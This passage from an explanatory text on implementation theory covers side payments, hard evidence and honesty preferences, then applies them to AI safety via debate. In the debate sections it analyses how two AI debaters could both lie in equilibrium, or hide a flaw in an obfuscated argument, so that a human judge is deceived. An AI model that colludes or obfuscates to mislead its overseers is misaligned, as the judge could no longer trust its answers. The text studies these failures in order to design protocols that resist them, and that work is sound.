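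The designer also needs to know how likely the types are. Suppose she and the first reporter both want the decision to match the second reporter's type, while the second reporter always wants option 0. The first reporter has only one possible type, but he knows which of the second reporter's types is more likely and the designer doesn't, so she does best by letting him decide. In a direct mechanism, reporters state only their types, so he can't pass on what he knows. The second reporter's claim doesn't help either, because she wants option 0 whatever her type. Whitmeyer shows that when at least two reporters have more than one type, the revelation principle holds in every environment only if the designer knows the reporters' common prior. If direct mechanisms may also ask the reporters for the prior, the designer only has to assume that they will play the equilibrium she prefers.

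With money, she can often do without this optimism.

### Betting against the other reports

In the example with three clues, nobody objects when everyone says tb, because nobody wants a different decision. But honest reporters say ta 20% of the time, so the designer can let reporter 1 bet on what reporter 2 will say. Reporter 1 wins 1 if reporter 2 says tb and pays 5 if she says ta. He loses 0.2 on average if she is honest, so he declines the bet, but he is certain to win if everyone says tb.

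Similar bets work against all 63 deceptions. An honest reporter says tb 80% of the time, while one who follows a fixed lie says it always, never or 20% of the time, so another reporter can always profit from the difference. Majority rule therefore satisfies Bayesian monotonicity once payments are possible. Because everyone values money, the environment is also economic, so by Jackson's theorem the designer can implement majority rule exactly, and no money changes hands when everyone is honest. The designer still needs an integer game and reporters who don't randomise.

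According to Sun's *Three Essays on Implementation Theory* (2015), Hitoshi Matsushima proved in 1993 that with side payments and strict incentive compatibility, Bayesian monotonicity holds for almost all probability distributions. Strict incentive compatibility means that every type does worse by lying than by telling the truth when the others are honest.

One can see why from the two inequalities that define Bayesian monotonicity. Suppose that under a deception α, type tᵢ pretends to be αᵢ(tᵢ). An objector's report stays fixed at αᵢ(tᵢ), so any *other* honest type would lose something by objecting, and a small enough bet won't tempt it. The designer therefore needs a bet that tᵢ expects to win under the deception and that an honest αᵢ(tᵢ) doesn't expect to win. Such a bet exists whenever the two expect different reports from the others. Betting fails only if, for every reporter i, every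 type tᵢ and every combination s of the others' reports,

Σ qᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = qᵢ(s | αᵢ(tᵢ)), summed over all the t₋ᵢ that report s under α.

Suppose every type expects exactly the reports that an honest reporter of its pretended type would expect. The designer then needs a change in the decision that is worth more money to some type tᵢ under the deception than to an honest αᵢ(tᵢ), the type that tᵢ pretends to be. She can offer a small chance of this change at a price between the two values. If no such change exists for any type, Bayesian monotonicity fails.

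This happens with Yan's two analysts when both always lie, but only because the probabilities of their signals are symmetric. Suppose instead that both signals are high with probability 34%, both are low with probability 32%, and each mixed pair has probability 17%. The compliance officer could bet that both reports will be low, winning 0.68 if they are and paying 0.32 otherwise. On average, she would break even if the analysts were honest and gain 0.02 if both always lied.

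The example also shows that the designer must know the probabilities accurately. If the true probabilities were 32% for two high signals and 34% for two low ones, the officer would take this bet when the analysts were honest and refuse it when they lied. "Almost all distributions" includes many that the designer couldn't tell apart from the exceptions.

Kim (2013), in *A Sufficient Condition for Bayesian Implementation with Side Payments*, reports that Matsushima's condition is equivalent to Bayesian monotonicity when incentive compatibility is strict. When types are independent, Kim finds a condition that needs only ordinary incentive compatibility. Independence helps because all of a reporter's types then have the same beliefs about the other reporters, so a bet that is unattractive to one honest type is unattractive to all.

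But bets can't catch every random lie. For instance, the clerk who said "high" at random said it as often as an honest clerk would.

### Paying for the product of two deviations

Whitmeyer uses private values to deal with random lies, and his mechanism needs no extra messages. In a private-values version of his game, suppose two reporters independently have type 1 with probability 10% and type 0 otherwise. Each wants to tell the truth if the other says 0 and to lie if the other says 1. A reporter gets 0 if he does what he wants and −1 if he doesn't. If both are honest, each gets −0.1 on average and would get −0.9 by lying. If both always lie, each says 1 with probability 90%, so lying gives −0.1 on average and honesty gives −0.9. Both reporters being honest and both always lying are therefore strict equilibria.

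The designer now adds a payment based on how far each report is from its expected frequency. Write 1[rᵢ = 1] for a number that is 1 if reporter i says 1 and 0 otherwise, and let

H = (1[r₁ = 1] − 0.1) · (1[r₂ = 1] − 0.1).

She pays κH to the first reporter and charges it to the second. With κ = 2, the first reporter receives these amounts from the second:

| | Second says 0 | Second says 1 |
|---|---|---|
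| First says 0 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| First says 1 | −0.18 | 1.62 |

If the second reporter is honest, the first gets an average of 0.1 × 1.62 − 0.9 × 0.18 = 0 by saying 1, and 0.9 × 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0 by saying 0. The same holds for the second reporter when the first is honest, so honest reporting remains an equilibrium with these payments.

They matter when the frequencies are wrong. Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second reporters say 1. Saying 1 instead of 0 earns the first reporter κ(y − 0.1) and costs the second κ(x − 0.1). If κ is at least 2, honesty is the only equilibrium:

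1. Suppose x is above 0.1. The first reporter must sometimes say 1 when his type is 0, which is worthwhile only if y is also above 0.1. But the second reporter now pays for saying 1. When her type is 0, she gains 1 − 2x + κ(x − 0.1), which is at least 0.8, by telling the truth. She never says 1 falsely, so y is at most 0.1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose x is below 0.1. The first reporter must sometimes say 0 when his type is 1, which is worthwhile only if y is below 0.1. But the second reporter now earns money by saying 1, so she always says it when it is true, and y is at least 0.1. This is also a contradiction.
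3. So x is exactly 0.1. The second reporter's payments then average zero, and the first says 1 as often as an honest reporter would. Since she cares only about what he says and not about his type, she is honest too. He then faces an honest reporter and is honest himself.

The argument also covers reporters who randomise. The payments make the first reporter want to match the second's deviation and the second want to avoid matching the first's, so they can't randomise with the wrong frequencies in equilibrium.

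The third step depends on private values. In Whitmeyer's original game, where both types are equally likely, a reporter cares whether the other reporter is *lying*. If both always lie, each still reports 1 with probability one half, so the payments average zero and neither wants to stop lying. No value of κ removes this equilibrium. Types must also be independent, so that both of a reporter's types expect the same reports from the other reporter. Otherwise, payments that average zero for one type may reward or punish the other type. Utility must also be additively separable in money, so that reporters don't mind the risk.

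With more types, Whitmeyer picks one reference report for each reporter and pairs the remaining reports across reporters, with one product for each pair. Any unpaired reports all belong to one reporter. He multiplies that reporter's payments by K and everyone else's by K². As K grows, the others' report frequencies approach the honest ones, and honesty is then strictly better for the reporter with unpaired reports as well.

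He shows that for any mechanism and any equilibrium in which the reporters are willing to take part, there is a direct mechanism that has truth as its only equilibrium and gives the designer almost the same expected payoff. She loses a little by making honesty strictly better than lying, which she does by occasionally using a menu of lotteries with prices. This menu can separate types that type diversity can't, because two types with the same preferences over lotteries may still differ in how much they would pay for their favourite option.

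When the multiples differ, the designer can lose money, because her payments average zero only if the reporters are honest. In the example with K = 10, if the reporters arrange for exactly one of them to say 1, the first pays 0.9 and the second receives 9, so the designer loses 8.1.

Limited liability is a problem even with equal multiples. For κ = 2, the second reporter may owe 1.62, although the decision itself can never make her worse off by more than 1. It remains an equilibrium for both reporters to lie unless κ is above 1, so payments of this form can't remove that equilibrium if she can't pay more than 0.81.

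A larger κ also requires the designer to know the frequencies more accurately. With κ = 2, honesty is still an equilibrium if the true probability of type 1 is 20%. With κ = 100, it is an equilibrium only if that probability is between about 9.2% and 10.8%.

### Cancelling the effect of other reports

Ollár and Penta (2017), in *Full Implementation and Belief Restrictions*, use payments to reduce the reporters' influence on each other. They prove that honesty is the only equilibrium if it is an equilibrium and the payments make each reporter's best report depend weakly enough on what the others say. The designer can weaken this dependence with only limited information about the reporters' beliefs, such as an average.

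The auctions in which γ measures how much one bidder's signal matters to another show how this can work. Suppose a bidder loses half the square of the difference between his true value and the value the designer calculates from the reports. Suppose also that everyone knows that the others' signals add up to M on average, whatever the bidder's own signal is. The designer pays him

γ · (his report) · (the sum of the others' reports − M).

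With these payments, a bidder who expects the others to understate their signals by a total of 0.5 expects to pay γ × 0.5 for each unit he exaggerates his own. This cancels his reason to make up for their understatement, so honesty is best whatever the others report. The payments work for any number of bidders n, even if γ = 1, whereas robust implementation without information about beliefs required γ < 1/(n − 1).

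If the designer underestimates M, each bidder overstates his signal by γ times the size of her error. The payments may still be too large for some bidders. For example, with three bidders, γ = 1 and M = 1, a bidder with a signal of 1 owes 1 if both others have signals of 0.

Ollár and Penta (2019), in *Implementation via Transfers with Identical but Unknown Distributions*, also study a designer who knows only that all types come from the same distribution. She can replace the known average with a comparison between other reporters, since their reports have the same average if they are honest. But this comparison can't detect lies that shift all the reports by the same amount.

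### Small payments, or none in equilibrium

Chen, Kunimoto and Sun (2016), in *Implementation with transfers*, prove that under private values, a designer can implement any incentive compatible rule with payments as small as she likes. The decision is always the one the rule prescribes. Sun explains that earlier mechanisms that could implement as many rules needed either large payments or infinitely many messages. The new mechanism is finite, works with two reporters and has no false equilibria, even if reporters randomise. They assume that any two types of a reporter differ in both their preferences over lotteries and their beliefs, and that reporters avoid weakly dominated strategies.

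Each reporter names its type K + 3 times in one message:

- The first report selects a lottery from a menu. The designer uses the menu with a small probability, and only if somebody's second and third reports differ. Honesty is therefore never worse than lying and sometimes better.
- She scores the second report as a forecast of the others' first reports, and the third as a forecast of their second reports. Once the earlier reports are honest, these are honest too.
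- She picks one of the other K reports at random and applies the rule to the types everyone named there. A reporter pays a small fine for each of these reports that contradicts its third report, and another if it was among the first to contradict.

Honesty then spreads from each of the K reports to the next, much as in Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, and the K needed can again be large. Suppose a reporter could gain at most 1 through the rule by lying. Suppose also that one of the reporter's types thinks another reporter will give good news with probability 70%, and a second type thinks the probability is 40%. If no payment may exceed 0.01, Sun's bounds require about a thousand reports.

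If the designer can make large payments, K = 1 is enough, and the rule doesn't have to be incentive compatible. But she may then have to make those payments in equilibrium too.

In two cases she pays nothing in equilibrium. The first is non-exclusive information, where she can replace the scores with a fine for any report that contradicts the others' earlier reports. Honest reporters never pay this fine. The second is an economy where everyone cares only about their own share. If the rule is strictly incentive compatible, she can sometimes use a reporter's later report and the others' earlier ones to decide that reporter's share. This gives the reporter a strict incentive to be honest without any score, so the types may be independent, and four reports are enough. This method doesn't work for a single decision that affects everyone, such as whether to approve a machine.

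Sun also shows that the mechanism with small payments has an equilibrium that still gives the right decision when the reporters' beliefs differ slightly from those the designer assumed. The main limitation is that the mechanism relies on private values. Chen and colleagues give an example with interdependent values in which it fails, and they need a further condition to rule out such cases. One difficulty is that the designer uses the menu only after somebody contradicts themselves. If certain types are more likely to do this, a contradiction is evidence about the others' types, and a reporter who cares about those types may then prefer a lottery meant for a different type.

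## Hard evidence and a preference for honesty

In the mechanisms so far, a reporter can send any message whatever the truth is, and he loses nothing by lying unless the designer penalizes it. This is why a designer who has only reports from the three inspectors who always want approval can't even approximate "approve only if safe". She may succeed if an inspector has evidence he can show in one state but not the other, or if he dislikes lying.

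Hard evidence is a message that a reporter can send only in some states, so presenting it proves that the true state is one of those. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, illustrate this with a man who may or may not be able to play the piano. If he can, he can prove it by playing. If he can't, he has no way to prove it, because a pianist could also hit random notes. A reporter can therefore hide evidence but can't present evidence he lacks. Most work on this subject assumes complete information, which means that every reporter knows the state and what evidence each of them has.

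### A certificate and a photograph

"Approve only if safe" fails Maskin monotonicity because it gives different outcomes in two states where everyone has the same preferences. Suppose one inspector has a certificate if the machine is safe and can't have one otherwise. The designer approves the machine if he presents the certificate and rejects it if he doesn't. If the machine is safe, the inspector wants approval, so he presents the certificate. If it isn't, he has nothing to present. The designer therefore always makes the right decision, without needing reports from the other two inspectors.

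Suppose instead that his evidence is a photograph of a crack, which exists only if the machine is *unsafe*. He now has an incentive to hide it. If he does, the inspectors can send the same messages they would send about a safe machine, and the designer will approve it. No mechanism can prevent this if approval is the best possible outcome for every inspector. The designer needs some way to reward the inspector for presenting the photograph.

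### Evidence-monotonicity

Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, cover both cases with one condition. They let the cost of presenting evidence depend on the state. Hard evidence costs nothing if the reporter has it, and more than any outcome could be worth to him if he doesn't. Let Uᵢ(a, e, s) be reporter i's utility from outcome a in state s when he presents evidence e. A rule f is evidence-monotonic if the designer can choose, for each state s, a costless piece of evidence eᵢ*(s) for every reporter, such that whenever f(s) ≠ f(t) there are a reporter i, an outcome b and a piece of evidence e′ with

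Uᵢ(f(s), eᵢ*(s), s) ≥ Uᵢ(b, e′, s) and Uᵢ(b, e′, t) > Uᵢ(f(s), eᵢ*(s), t).

This is Maskin monotonicity with evidence added to each outcome. If every message costs nothing in every state, the two conditions are the same.

With the certificate, the condition holds for both false reports. If everyone calls an unsafe machine safe, the inspector lacks the certificate that should accompany the claim, so he would rather present nothing and have the machine approved. If everyone calls a safe machine unsafe, he would rather present the certificate and get approval. With the photograph and no rewards, the condition fails when everyone calls an unsafe machine safe, because nobody prefers any b to approval.

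To see why the condition is necessary, take a mechanism that implements f and an equilibrium in state s in which the reporters present e*(s). If nobody has a suitable b and e′ for state t, every deviation that was unprofitable in s is also unprofitable in t. The same messages and evidence then form an equilibrium in t, so f(t) must equal f(s).

Kartik and Tercieux prove that the condition is also sufficient with at least three reporters in an economic environment, by adapting the canonical mechanism with its integer game. If all the reporters but one agree on state s and present the evidence for it, the remaining reporter gets the outcome he asks for, unless he would have wanted to present his evidence and get that outcome in state s. The inspector with the photograph can thus ask for approval and a small bonus. The designer can agree because the inspector couldn't have produced the photograph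 if the machine were safe. The other inspectors then want to start the integer game and win money themselves, so the false claim can't be part of an equilibrium. The designer pays nothing in the honest equilibrium.

They require that reporters bear no evidence costs in equilibrium, which rules out some familiar solutions. Suppose an employer wants to hire the ablest worker at a wage equal to his productivity, and education is useless but costs abler workers less. If the workers overstate their abilities, education costs them more than it would if their claims were true. This higher cost gives nobody a new reason to object, so the employer can't implement her rule.

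Limits on time or space can also weaken evidence. Suppose one expert knows which of two propositions are true but can prove only one. If he proves proposition A, the designer can't tell whether B is also true. When both are true, she has to choose the same outcome as when only A is true or as when only B is true. She may do better if she can hear his claim first and then pick at random which proposition he must prove. The same limit can't hold for three or more experts who can each prove one proposition, because one could prove A and another B, although Kartik and Tercieux state that it does.

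### Partial proofs and small payments

Ben-Porath and Lipman study evidence that narrows down the state without necessarily identifying it. They want the mechanism to work whatever the reporters' preferences are. One of their examples is a judge who wants a defendant to pay exactly for the damage he caused. Both parties know the damage, but the plaintiff always wants more and the defendant always wants to pay less.

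If preferences don't depend on the state, the designer can implement a rule only if the rule gives the same outcome in any two states where every reporter has the same evidence. Ben-Porath and Lipman call this condition measurability, but it differs from Abreu and Matsushima's condition of that name. They prove that it is also sufficient, for any preferences, if the designer can use payments. With large payments, two reporters who take turns are enough if their utilities are bounded. With arbitrarily small payments, the designer needs an integer game and at least three reporters who can each present all their evidence at once. In both cases nobody pays anything in equilibrium.

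Their results still hold if reporters can forge evidence at any positive cost, even one far below the value of a favourable decision. Evidence-monotonicity helps explain why. Suppose the machine is unsafe, everyone claims that it is safe, and the inspector has forged the certificate. He would rather have the same approval without the cost of forgery, which gives him an objection that he wouldn't have if the certificate were real. The simple mechanism that approves whenever the inspector presents a certificate lacks this protection, so it fails if forgery costs less than approval is worth.

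### Naming a state and presenting evidence

Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, remove the integer game. Each reporter names a state and presents evidence, and the designer applies the rule to the state that one particular reporter names. In their example, a government must decide on a building project whose threat to the environment is low, medium or high. A construction firm always wants to build, and an environmental organisation always wants to stop the project. If the threat is medium or high, the firm has a study that rules out "low". If the threat is high, both the firm and the organisation can prove that it is high.

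Suppose the decision is worth at most 1 to each of them. The government sets these payments:

- If one side refutes the other's claim, the side that made the claim pays it 5.
- A side pays 2 if anyone fails to present all the evidence they would have if that side's claim were true.
- A side pays 1 if the two claims disagree about what evidence that side has.
- If any claim lacks full support, each side pays up to 1, and less the more states its evidence rules out.

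Suppose the threat is medium. If the organisation claims "low", the firm presents its study and collects 5. If either side claims "high", nobody can refute the claim, but nobody can present the proof that would exist if the threat were high. The claim costs 2, and both sides present all their evidence to reduce the last fine. "Medium" then has full support, so the claimant does better by switching to it.

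That leaves the firm's claim of "low", which only its own study can refute. Since the organisation now says "medium", the firm has to present the study or pay a fine for leaving that claim unsupported. But the two claims still differ on whether the firm has a study, which costs the firm 1. That is more than it could gain from the decision, so it says "medium" too. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this method works for every rule that meets Ben-Porath and Lipman's condition, even if reporters randomise, and that nobody pays in equilibrium.

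### Evidence that reporters have only by chance

Research doesn't always produce conclusive evidence. In *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence*, Banerjee and Chen (2025) consider three firms that want the right to drill an oil deposit, whatever its size. All three know whether it is small, medium or large. Each firm's tests independently have a 40% chance of producing a study that rules out a small deposit if the deposit is medium, and a 60% chance if it is large. The government wants to give a medium deposit to a local firm and a large one to a big corporation.

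It can't do this without making payments in equilibrium. If the deposit is large, the firms can claim that it is medium and present their studies only two-thirds of the time when they have them. The studies then appear 40% of the time, just as they would if the claim were true. Banerjee and Chen call this a perfect deception, meaning that in state s every reporter presents each collection of evidence exactly as often as an honest reporter would in state s′.

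Their condition, no perfect deceptions, requires f(s) = f(s′) whenever the reporters in state s have a perfect deception for s′ and no evidence they might have in s could refute s′. The condition is necessary because, in that case, the reporters can use their equilibrium strategies for s′ when the state is s. Banerjee and Chen prove that it is also sufficient when there are two or more reporters, even if they randomise, and their mechanism doesn't use an integer game.

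If the deposit is medium, the firms can't pass it off as large, because they have studies only 40% of the time. A rival could bet 1 at even odds that a firm will present no study. He would lose 0.2 on average if the deposit were large and the firm honest, but gain at least 0.2 on average if the deposit were medium. The rule still fails, because a perfect deception in one direction is enough.

A small change in the evidence makes the rule implementable. Suppose that when the deposit is large, a firm's tests have a 10% chance of proving it. A firm can then sometimes refute the claim that a large deposit is medium, and the designer can reward it for doing so. The rule is also implementable if firms don't randomise. A firm that either always presents its study when it has one or always hides it will present a study 60% of the time or never, so it can't match a rate of 40%.

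The government could also make small payments in equilibrium. The deception works because a firm loses nothing by hiding a study, so a small reward for every study presented would stop it. Banerjee and Chen prove that with such payments, two other conditions are necessary and sufficient, even for reporters who only discard bad strategies. First, the reporters' beliefs about each other's evidence, or about each other's beliefs, must differ whenever the outcome does. Second, if the others are honest, no reporter may gain by claiming a type whose evidence he could present. The government's rule meets both conditions if it follows the majority of the firms' claims. The proof, however, uses Abreu and Matsushima's long chains of reasoning.

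### Reporters who are unsure of the state

If each firm sees only its own signal about the deposit, a deception must also work for every type that a reporter thinks another might have, every type that those types consider possible, and so on. Each of these types must expect the same reports from the others as it would if it were the type it pretends to be and the others were honest. Banerjee and Chen's generalised condition requires the same outcome in two states if such a deception leads from one to the other and no evidence could refute any of the false claims.

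This condition is necessary and sufficient when information is non-exclusive. It is also sufficient when each reporter has small informational size, and the expected payments then go to zero as the number of reporters grows. The mechanism has to include bets by reporters on whether others will object, whether others will make such bets, and so on, because someone who recognizes a deception may otherwise be too many steps away from the reporter whose lie matters.

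Neither case includes three reporters with independent clues. Kartik and Tercieux conjecture that, for private information in general, evidence weakens Bayesian monotonicity much as it weakens Maskin monotonicity.

### Reporters who dislike lying

A designer can treat the statement "the state is s" as evidence. A reporter who makes the statement loses no utility if it is true and a small amount ε if it is false. Kartik and Tercieux show that every rule is then evidence-monotonic. Suppose the state is t and everyone claims that it is s. A reporter who dislikes lying would rather say t, even if the outcome stays the same. If s were true, he would gain nothing by saying t, so the designer can safely allow this objection.

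The designer can therefore implement every rule when there are at least three reporters in an economic environment. Kartik and Tercieux credit Matsushima (2008) with the first results of this kind and say that Dutta and Sen (2012) proved a slightly stronger result with a remarkably simple mechanism.

Any positive ε is enough, and only one reporter in each state has to dislike lying, though it can be a different reporter in different states. The designer doesn't have to know who it is, but the other reporters do, because complete information includes this fact. If nobody dislikes lying and there is no other evidence, the rule must again satisfy Maskin monotonicity.

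A slight dislike of lying can be useless outside economic environments. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2018) report that if all the reporters are partly honest, every rule that satisfies unanimity is implementable. Unanimity requires the rule to choose an outcome that everyone likes best, when there is one. "Approve only if safe" violates unanimity because it withholds approval in unsafe cases, even though all three inspectors always like approval best.

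No mechanism without payments can implement that rule if each inspector values approval more than honesty. Suppose the machine is unsafe. Of all the combinations of messages that lead to approval, take one with the fewest lies. An inspector who is lying in it would lose the approval by switching to the truth, because otherwise a combination with fewer lies would also lead to approval. So he keeps lying, and the designer approves an unsafe machine in equilibrium.

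With private information, one honest reporter may not be enough even if everyone wants the right decision. In the example with three clues and majority rule, when everyone always says tb, a reporter of type ta can't affect the outcome, so the slightest dislike of lying makes it tell the truth. But if only reporters 1 and 2 dislike lying, there is an equilibrium in which they both always say tb and reporter 3 always says ta. Reporter 3 can't change the outcome and doesn't mind lying. Reporters 1 and 2 could each change it, but if either is of type ta, telling the truth would lower its chance of a right decision from 0.64 to 0.36. The designer always picks b and is wrong 10.4% of the time, as before.

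If all three reporters dislike lying, however slightly, reporter 3 tells the truth because lying gains it nothing. Reporters 1 and 2 then want to be honest as well, and everyone telling the truth is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises. But if the reporters want to agree with each other even slightly more than they dislike lying, everyone saying tb is an equilibrium again.

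## Debate between two AI systems as a reporting mechanism

Two reporters who know the same things can check each other if each has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's claims. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems get the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

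In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. The first debater suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument instead of everything that matters about the two places. That can be enough if both debaters always make their strongest point, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

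The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth in *every* Nash equilibrium, which would be full implementation.

### How debate fits the model

The debaters are the reporters, their answers and statements are the messages, and the judge's rule for reaching a verdict is the outcome function. The simplest version assumes that both debaters know the right answer, so it is closer to Maskin's complete-information setting than to the example with three private clues.

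Each debater wants to win whatever the truth is, just as the inspectors always want approval. The debaters' statements alone therefore can't help the designer, and the judge must be able to check something. Checkable steps serve as hard evidence. When the material is too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, and they point out that debate works only if the debaters can't lie about these parts.

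"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits, where the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The model fits AI debate less well in two respects. In implementation theory, reporters differ in what they know, and a reporter who would gain from an objection always makes it. Two AI debaters may have the same information but too little computing power to find the objection. The theory also takes the reporters' preferences as given. In debate, the designer chooses the training rewards, but she can't be sure that the trained systems care only about those rewards.

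### Glazer and Rubinstein's debates

Economists had already asked how to design a debate. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) models a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Each of five aspects of the question favours one outcome, and the listener wants the outcome that most of them favour. Two debaters know which outcome each aspect favours, but the first always wants outcome 1 and the second always wants outcome 2. A debater can prove that an aspect favours his side only if it does.

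If there were time for three arguments, the listener could ask one debater to prove three aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments, and look for the rules that give the fewest wrong decisions over the 32 possible states:

| Form of debate | A best rule | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | He wins if both concern aspects 1 to 3, or both concern 4 and 5 | 4 |
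| Both give one argument at the same time | The second wins if his aspect is next to the first's when all five stand in a circle | 5 |
| One argues and the other replies | Each argument has its own list of winning replies | 3 |

Under the first rule, a debater with at least three aspects on his side always has two in the same group, so he never loses unfairly. The four mistakes occur when he has exactly two and both are in the same group.

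In the best rule for a debate with a reply, only aspect 2 answers aspect 1, and only aspect 4 answers aspect 3. Aspects 1 and 3 therefore don't answer each other, although every aspect counts equally. The listener learns from the choice of reply as well as from its content. A debater who answers aspect 1 with aspect 3 in effect admits that he couldn't use aspect 2.

As Glazer and Rubinstein note, the state here determines what a debater can prove and not, as in standard implementation theory, what he wants.

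They also mention a debate in which the listener makes no mistakes, provided the first debater may make claims without proof. The first debater names three aspects that he says are on his side, and the second debater wins if he proves that one of them isn't. If the first debater is right, he can name three that are on his side, and if he is wrong, any three he names include at least one that isn't. The listener has to check only one argument, because the second debater knows which claim to attack.

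### What zero-sum scoring buys

This example uses invented numbers to show what the designer gains by making the debaters' scores add up to zero. Each debater names either the true answer or the false one. If they name the same answer, the designer adopts it and each scores 0. If they disagree, the designer adopts the choice of a judge who is right 80% of the time. The debater the judge sides with scores +1 and the other scores −1.

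If both debaters lie, each gets 0. A debater that switches to the truth wins 80% of the time and expects 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so lying together is not an equilibrium. If both tell the truth, a debater that switches to the lie expects −0.6. Telling the truth is therefore better whatever the other debater does, and no integer game is needed.

Zero-sum scoring doesn't achieve this without a competent judge. If the judge were right only half the time, every combination of answers would be an equilibrium. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same expected scores, but they needn't give the same answer. The scoring does ensure that the debaters can't both raise their scores by acting together. Irving and colleagues argue, for a similar reason, that remembering earlier debates makes no difference to the debaters' optimal play.

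Now suppose that both debaters also value the adoption of the false answer at v. One debater's expected payoffs are:

| | The other tells the truth | The other lies |
|---|---|---|
| It tells the truth | 0 | 0.6 + 0.2v |
| It lies | −0.6 + 0.2v | v |

Lying together is an equilibrium when v is at least 0.6 + 0.2v, or v ≥ 0.75. Telling the truth together is an equilibrium when −0.6 + 0.2v is at most 0, or v ≤ 3. When v is between 0.75 and 3, the game has both equilibria, and the debaters prefer the one in which they lie. If v is 2, a debater will tell the truth only if it thinks the other will do so with a probability of at least 5/6.

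A better judge does little to prevent the joint lie. Even if the judge were always right, lying together would be an equilibrium once v reached 1, because a debater that told the truth instead would gain 1 and lose v. Increasing the reward for winning and the penalty for losing works better. If the winner got 10 and the loser −10, the original judge would prevent the joint lie until v reached 7.5.

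It also helps if the debaters have different preferences. If only one of them values the false answer, the other always does better by telling the truth, and the first then has no reason to lie unless v exceeds 3. Using two copies of the same model is risky because they would probably share any preference that training gave them by accident.

### Arguments that neither debater can refute

Debaters with unlimited computing power can help a weak judge answer very hard questions. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With one adviser, such a judge can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Debate between optimal players extends the judge's reach to PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

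Suppose the question is how many primes there are below about a million. The first debater gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and the second debater says which. The first debater then splits that half again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

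The second debater must know at every step which half contains the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem that arises when it doesn't, now called the obfuscated arguments problem. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two huge primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains one. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which.

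Bayesian monotonicity guarantees that a profitable objection exists, but not that anyone can compute it.

One solution is to require less search from the debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check, which for a large computer program would mean explaining every line.

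### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the step-by-step narrowing but no longer require anyone to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. After the estimator has given a probability for the original claim, each round goes as follows:

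1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and these imply a new probability for the current claim.
3. If the new probability differs from the old one, the prover gains the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses it if it predicted the opposite.
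4. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human's judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The scores are zero-sum, and the possible gain grows each round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the human.

In the example with factors, suppose one of ten ranges contains a factor and neither system can tell which. The estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing it. Whichever range the prover picks probably contains no factor, so the estimator's error is only 0.1. After another such round, the error is at most about 0.01, and the prover has little to gain from the error.

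The guarantee has two parts. First, a prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and makes a stable argument earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against any estimator. Here d is the number of levels of subclaims, and ρ measures stability in the sense that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Second, for every prover strategy, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff below 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times its share of right answers, plus a small error. This second part holds equally for unstable or obfuscated arguments.

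Together these imply that the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium where it moves first, meaning that it commits to a strategy and the other player responds. Here ε is a small bound on how often the assumptions fail. The result resembles virtual implementation, except that this protocol may fail completely on a few questions.

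The assumptions are strong. A proof in which every one of q steps must be right has ρ = q, so the protocol may reject a correct mathematical argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the safe side and suggest leaving such arguments to proof-checking software. The estimator must also be larger than the prover by a factor that includes 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the right answers, so nobody can run it. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

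### Spot checks with a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the second debater's task further. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The second debater, called the checker, first tests whether the conclusion depends too heavily on a few subclaims. If so, the prover loses. Otherwise the checker picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on that subclaim, until a human judges the last one.

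Suppose the prover claims that a statistical assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers support it. If in fact fewer than half do, at least a sixth of all the papers are falsely counted as support. A paper drawn at random from the supposed supporters then has a probability of at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 of being falsely counted. But if the prover claims that 50 papers out of 99 are in favour, one false claim could reverse the majority and a random check would probably miss it, so the prover loses for relying on such a delicate argument.

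For other kinds of argument, the checker gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 such that

Σ tᵢ ≥ 1, summed over any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion.

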